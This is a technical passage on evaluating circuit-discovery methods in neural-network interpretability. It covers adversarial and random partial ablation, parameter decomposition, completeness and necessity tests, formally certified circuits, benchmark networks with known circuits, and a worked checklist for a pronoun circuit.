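$$\min_K\Big[\max_{r\in[0,1]^n}\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}L(x_b;K,r)+\lambda|K|\Big].$$

Each excluded part $j$ outputs $r_j y_j+(1-r_j)\bar y_j$, where $y_j$ is its normal output and $\bar y_j$ is either zero or the mean of that output. Gradient ascent on the vector $r$ finds harmful values, and the usual mask search then adjusts $K$ to withstand them. The ascent can leave on the nodes that keep the residual stream large, so a weak signal stays weak even when normalization is not frozen.

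The adversary has to use one $r$ for the whole batch, or it will also break sound circuits. Suppose 100 excluded parts each add random noise of +0.1 or −0.1 to the logit difference on each prompt. The total is usually about 1 in size. An adversary that chooses separately for each prompt can leave on only the 50 or so parts that happen to lower the logit difference, for a total drop of about 5. If it must make one choice for 100 prompts, most of the noise averages out, and its best choice lowers the logit difference by only about 0.4 per prompt. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shares one choice across the batch in its evaluations, with the aim of finding systematic defects that would show up on many inputs.

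### How parameter decomposition arrived at adversaries

The idea comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights and looks for the few pieces that matter on each input. The first version (Braun et al., 2025) ranked the pieces by gradient attribution and ran the network on the top $k$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that each piece in this version took as much memory as the whole network, and that the method recovered known mechanisms only for a very narrow range of settings.

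Their replacement uses smaller pieces, each a matrix that reads one direction of the activations and writes one direction. A small trained function predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The method then multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ drawn evenly from } (0,1),$$

and trains the result to match the original output. A piece with importance 1 always stays on, while one with importance 0 may take any strength. A penalty pushes the importances down. This recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model they tried, including two that the earlier method could hardly decompose.

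Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 paper decomposes a four-layer transformer language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 matter at a typical token position. When they trained with random ablations alone, an adversary could still find combinations of ablations that made the output worse than random guessing. Random sampling rarely finds such combinations. If the damage requires ten particular pieces on and ten others off, switching each piece on or off at random produces that combination about once in a million tries.

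Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition against an adversary, then measured how well it withstood a new one. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The decomposition failed against a strong adversary despite its training, so passing such a test means little unless the researcher also reports how many steps the adversary took. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough adversary can exploit noise, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

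One experiment applied both kinds of test to the model's prediction of "her" in "The princess lost her crown", which has a probability of 0.586. Learning importance values and using them directly as the ablation, which amounts to ordinary mask learning, produced a circuit of six pieces in two pathways. One pathway carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favors a pronoun.

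| Network | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.586 |
| Six pieces, importance values as the mask | 0.895 |
| Six pieces, random partial ablation of the rest | 0.969 |
| Six pieces, adversarial partial ablation of the rest | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces even predicted "her" after "The lady lost". A search that used an adversary kept 150 pieces, and the six correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways in that larger circuit. So the mechanism probably belongs to the unmasked network and was not created by the small mask. The small mask left out everything that keeps other predictions down, but this had no visible effect under full ablation, which switched off those other predictions as well.

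Bushnaq and colleagues think earlier learned masks are very unlikely to withstand adversarial ablation, but they ran experiments only on their own decomposition, not on the circuits that other groups published.

A mask-created circuit can pass the test if the adversary is too weak, or if it can only adjust larger components than the mask could. For example, a joint mask over weights and edges may create a computation inside a head by deleting some of its weights, and an adversary that can only scale whole heads cannot restore them. The test can also reject a reasonable description. In the version of the cancellation with a third node C, which adds $3x$, a circuit that keeps only C works if A and B are both off but loses most of its signal if only A is off. Bushnaq and colleagues count A and B as important in such cases, but someone who only wants to know what produces the answer could reasonably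 say that C does.

### Removing the circuit

A necessity test deletes the circuit from the intact network and measures what remains of the behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls the result completeness. If $m$ is the score on the task, it is

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{m(\text{network without circuit})-m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{intact network})-m(\text{everything ablated})},$$

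and a perfect circuit scores 0. If the intact network's logit difference is 4, everything ablated gives 0 and the network without the circuit still gives 1, the circuit scores 0.25.

Redundancy makes such tests hard to interpret, as with the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes arrangements of parts as logic gates. Two parts form an AND gate if the output needs both, an OR gate if either is enough, and an ADDER if each contributes part of the output. The paper argues that current search methods, including learned masks, fail to isolate the OR gates. Comparing two ways of patching a single part shows why. Corrupting one part in a run on the normal prompt tests necessity, and restoring one part in a run on the corrupted prompt tests sufficiency.

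| Gate | Corrupt one part in the normal run | Restore one part in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Behavior disappears | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | Behavior returns |
| ADDER | Behavior weakens | Behavior partly returns |

A researcher who only removes parts will therefore miss OR gates, and may dismiss a real mechanism because the network has a spare.

Removing parts of a network can also damage it for reasons unrelated to the task. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model predicts a closing angle bracket, which it does with probability 0.547. Removing nearly all the output pieces of the last attention layer lowered this only to 0.498, but removing the one remaining piece essentially destroyed the prediction. They suspect that this piece sets the typical size of the activations and plays no sophisticated role. A mask-created circuit that includes such a piece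 will look necessary. Comparing the result with deletions of random sets of the same size helps little, because few random sets contain the piece. Checking whether the deletion also ruins unrelated tasks is more useful.

The same experiment shows why necessity is worth testing in the intact network rather than the masked one. Removing the output of the first of these attention layers from the intact network at the last position cut the probability to 0.015. In the masked circuit, the same removal left the probability at about 1, and only adversarial ablation of the rest reproduced the drop (0.021).

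*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned such comparisons into statistical tests. Its independence test checks whether the network's performance without the circuit still depends on the intact network's performance, and a circuit passes if the test finds no dependence. Of four circuits in trained models, only the one for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed, with a p-value of 0.67. The circuits for the name task, "greater than" and a Python documentation task failed, with p-values of 0.01 or less. The paper's minimality test compares the effect of knocking out each edge with a reference distribution. Only the induction circuit of the four passed this test as well, and in the documentation circuit fewer than half of the edges had a significant effect.

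The independence and minimality tests are not aimed at circuits that the mask creates. The independence test gives some protection, because deleting parts that the network doesn't use should leave its performance much as it was. But a failure to detect dependence may also result from too few prompts or from general damage to the network. A created circuit should do well on the minimality test, because a mask search with a size penalty removes edges that the circuit can spare.

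Later studies repeatedly found that published circuits fall short. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 result by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the name circuit fails systematically on certain types of ordinary input. These failures had been hidden because the circuit's average score was good.

### Certified circuits

Tests on sampled prompts say nothing certain about the inputs in between. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and have the verifier bound the gap between the two outputs. An input certificate states that, for every input $z$ in a continuous range $\mathcal Z$,

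$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta ,$$

where $f_G$ is the intact network, $f_C$ the circuit with fixed ablation values and $\delta$ the tolerance. A patching certificate fixes the input and lets the excluded parts take any activations that they reach on some input in the range.

The experiments used small image classifiers from the verification literature. The removable parts were neurons in the handwritten-digit networks and convolutional filters in the others. A greedy search removed parts one at a time, accepting each removal if the remaining circuit passed a test, which was either an ordinary check on samples or the certificate. The table shows how many of the circuits tested on samples held up over the whole range, as certified circuits do by construction.

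| Dataset | Hold over the input range | Hold over the patching range (mean ablation) | Time to certify inputs | Time to certify patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 33.3% | 50 min | 90 min |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 55.7% | 10 min | 12 min |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 27.6% | 40.5% | 17 min | 48 min |
| TaxiNet aircraft camera | 9.5% | 63.3% | 3 min | 3 min |

The ordinary searches took under a second. Certified circuits were about as large as ordinary ones, with 19 filters compared to 16 for CIFAR-10 inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, so nobody can yet certify a circuit in a large language model this way.

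The width of the patching range matters as much as the guarantee. If the range contains only inputs nearly identical to the reference input, the excluded parts keep nearly their normal activations, and even a circuit with hardly any parts will match the network. The range therefore tests the circuit only if it includes inputs that substantially change those activations.

Hadad and colleagues also prove conditions under which a faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Zero ablation isn't monotonic because, with the cancelling nodes, adding B to a circuit that contains only A destroys the answer. A test that combines input and patching certificates is monotonic if the patching range includes the input range and any mixture of activations from different inputs is also allowed. Under that condition, a circuit can't pass only because some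 other part is missing.

Even complete certainty about a circuit's outputs doesn't establish which mechanism the network uses. For example, consider a toy network that outputs the XOR of six nodes. One node carries the input $x_2$, two carry $x_1$, two carry $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and one is always 0. Equal signals cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$. The first node alone gives the correct output on every input. A circuit with one $x_1$ node and one $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ node does too, and it stops working if either node is removed. A verifier would accept both circuits.

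*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that limited edits to the dataset won't change which components the discovery method selects. It applies randomized smoothing to the method, taking the most frequent result over many random perturbations. This stability doesn't show that a circuit belongs to the unmasked network, because a search that builds the same false mechanism every time would also be stable.

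### Networks with known circuits

If researchers know the right circuit, they can check a search against it directly. Bhaskar and colleagues did this with Tracr models, but compiled weights look unlike those of a trained network. As *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains, InterpBench's builders start from a Tracr model and train a new transformer to preserve its computation and circuit, which gives weights closer to those from ordinary training. According to the same paper, there is no known established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers.

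Known circuits are useful for checking whether these tests work. Geng and colleagues compared one InterpBench circuit with altered versions of the same size, and zero-ablation faithfulness ranked the pair wrongly 72% of the time. In those cases, the circuit with the better score agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. Researchers can tell that the score is wrong on prompts where they know the right answer in advance.

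Success on constructed networks carries over poorly to other models. Both Tracr circuits passed the independence and minimality tests that most circuits from trained models failed. The clearest case is parameter decomposition, where random ablation recovered every toy mechanism but failed on a language model in ways that the toy models had not revealed. Constructed networks are an easy test because they contain little that a mask could exploit, so a method that fails on them has a serious problem.

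*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants a behavior in a real model by adding small trainable adapters. Training examples for that behavior update only a chosen set of units in each adapter, while all other data updates every unit. Deleting the set and testing on new prompts shows whether the behavior depends on it. If a search then returns a working circuit outside the set, the mask created that circuit. The method can't identify a false circuit inside the set, because it doesn't reveal which units in the set produce the behavior. The set may also contain units that suppress the behavior when the rest of the adapter is off.

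### A checklist for one circuit

Drori's pronoun circuit, which lost all its query and key nodes, works through two nodes that supply an attention head's values. One raises "she" and lowers "he", and the other does the reverse.

| Test | Run? | Result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything else | Yes | Low loss. Pruning needs about ten nodes for this task |
| Compare attention with the intact network | Yes | Fails. The original head attends to the name, the pruned head to all tokens equally |
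| Run the search on a nonsense task | Yes | The search succeeds, with about 30 nodes |
| Freeze the normalization | Yes, by repeating the search | Circuits become much larger at the same loss |
| Ablate random or adversarial subsets | No | Needs only the trained model and the circuit |
| Delete the circuit from the intact network | No | Drori ranked single nodes by the damage their removal did. The circuits he checked missed most of the top 20 |
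| Certify a range of inputs or ablations | No | Hadad and colleagues' experiments cover only image classifiers |
| Compare with a known mechanism | Impossible | The model learned from stories, so nobody knows the right circuit |

The attention comparison shows that the network does not average evenly over the prompt, but it does not show whether the network uses the two value nodes. Partial ablation would test that with little compute. Putting back all the query and key nodes should strengthen the circuit's signal, because the original head attends to the name. Putting back only some of them might shift the head's attention to another word, and an adversary would look for a combination that does this. The last test is to delete the two value nodes from the intact network, measure its pronouns, and repeat this with other pairs of value nodes from that head. If only deleting the original pair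 changes the pronouns, the mask probably found the right nodes but lost the attention pattern that goes with them. If deleting the original pair does not change them, either another part of the network also carries the gender of the name or the mask created the circuit.
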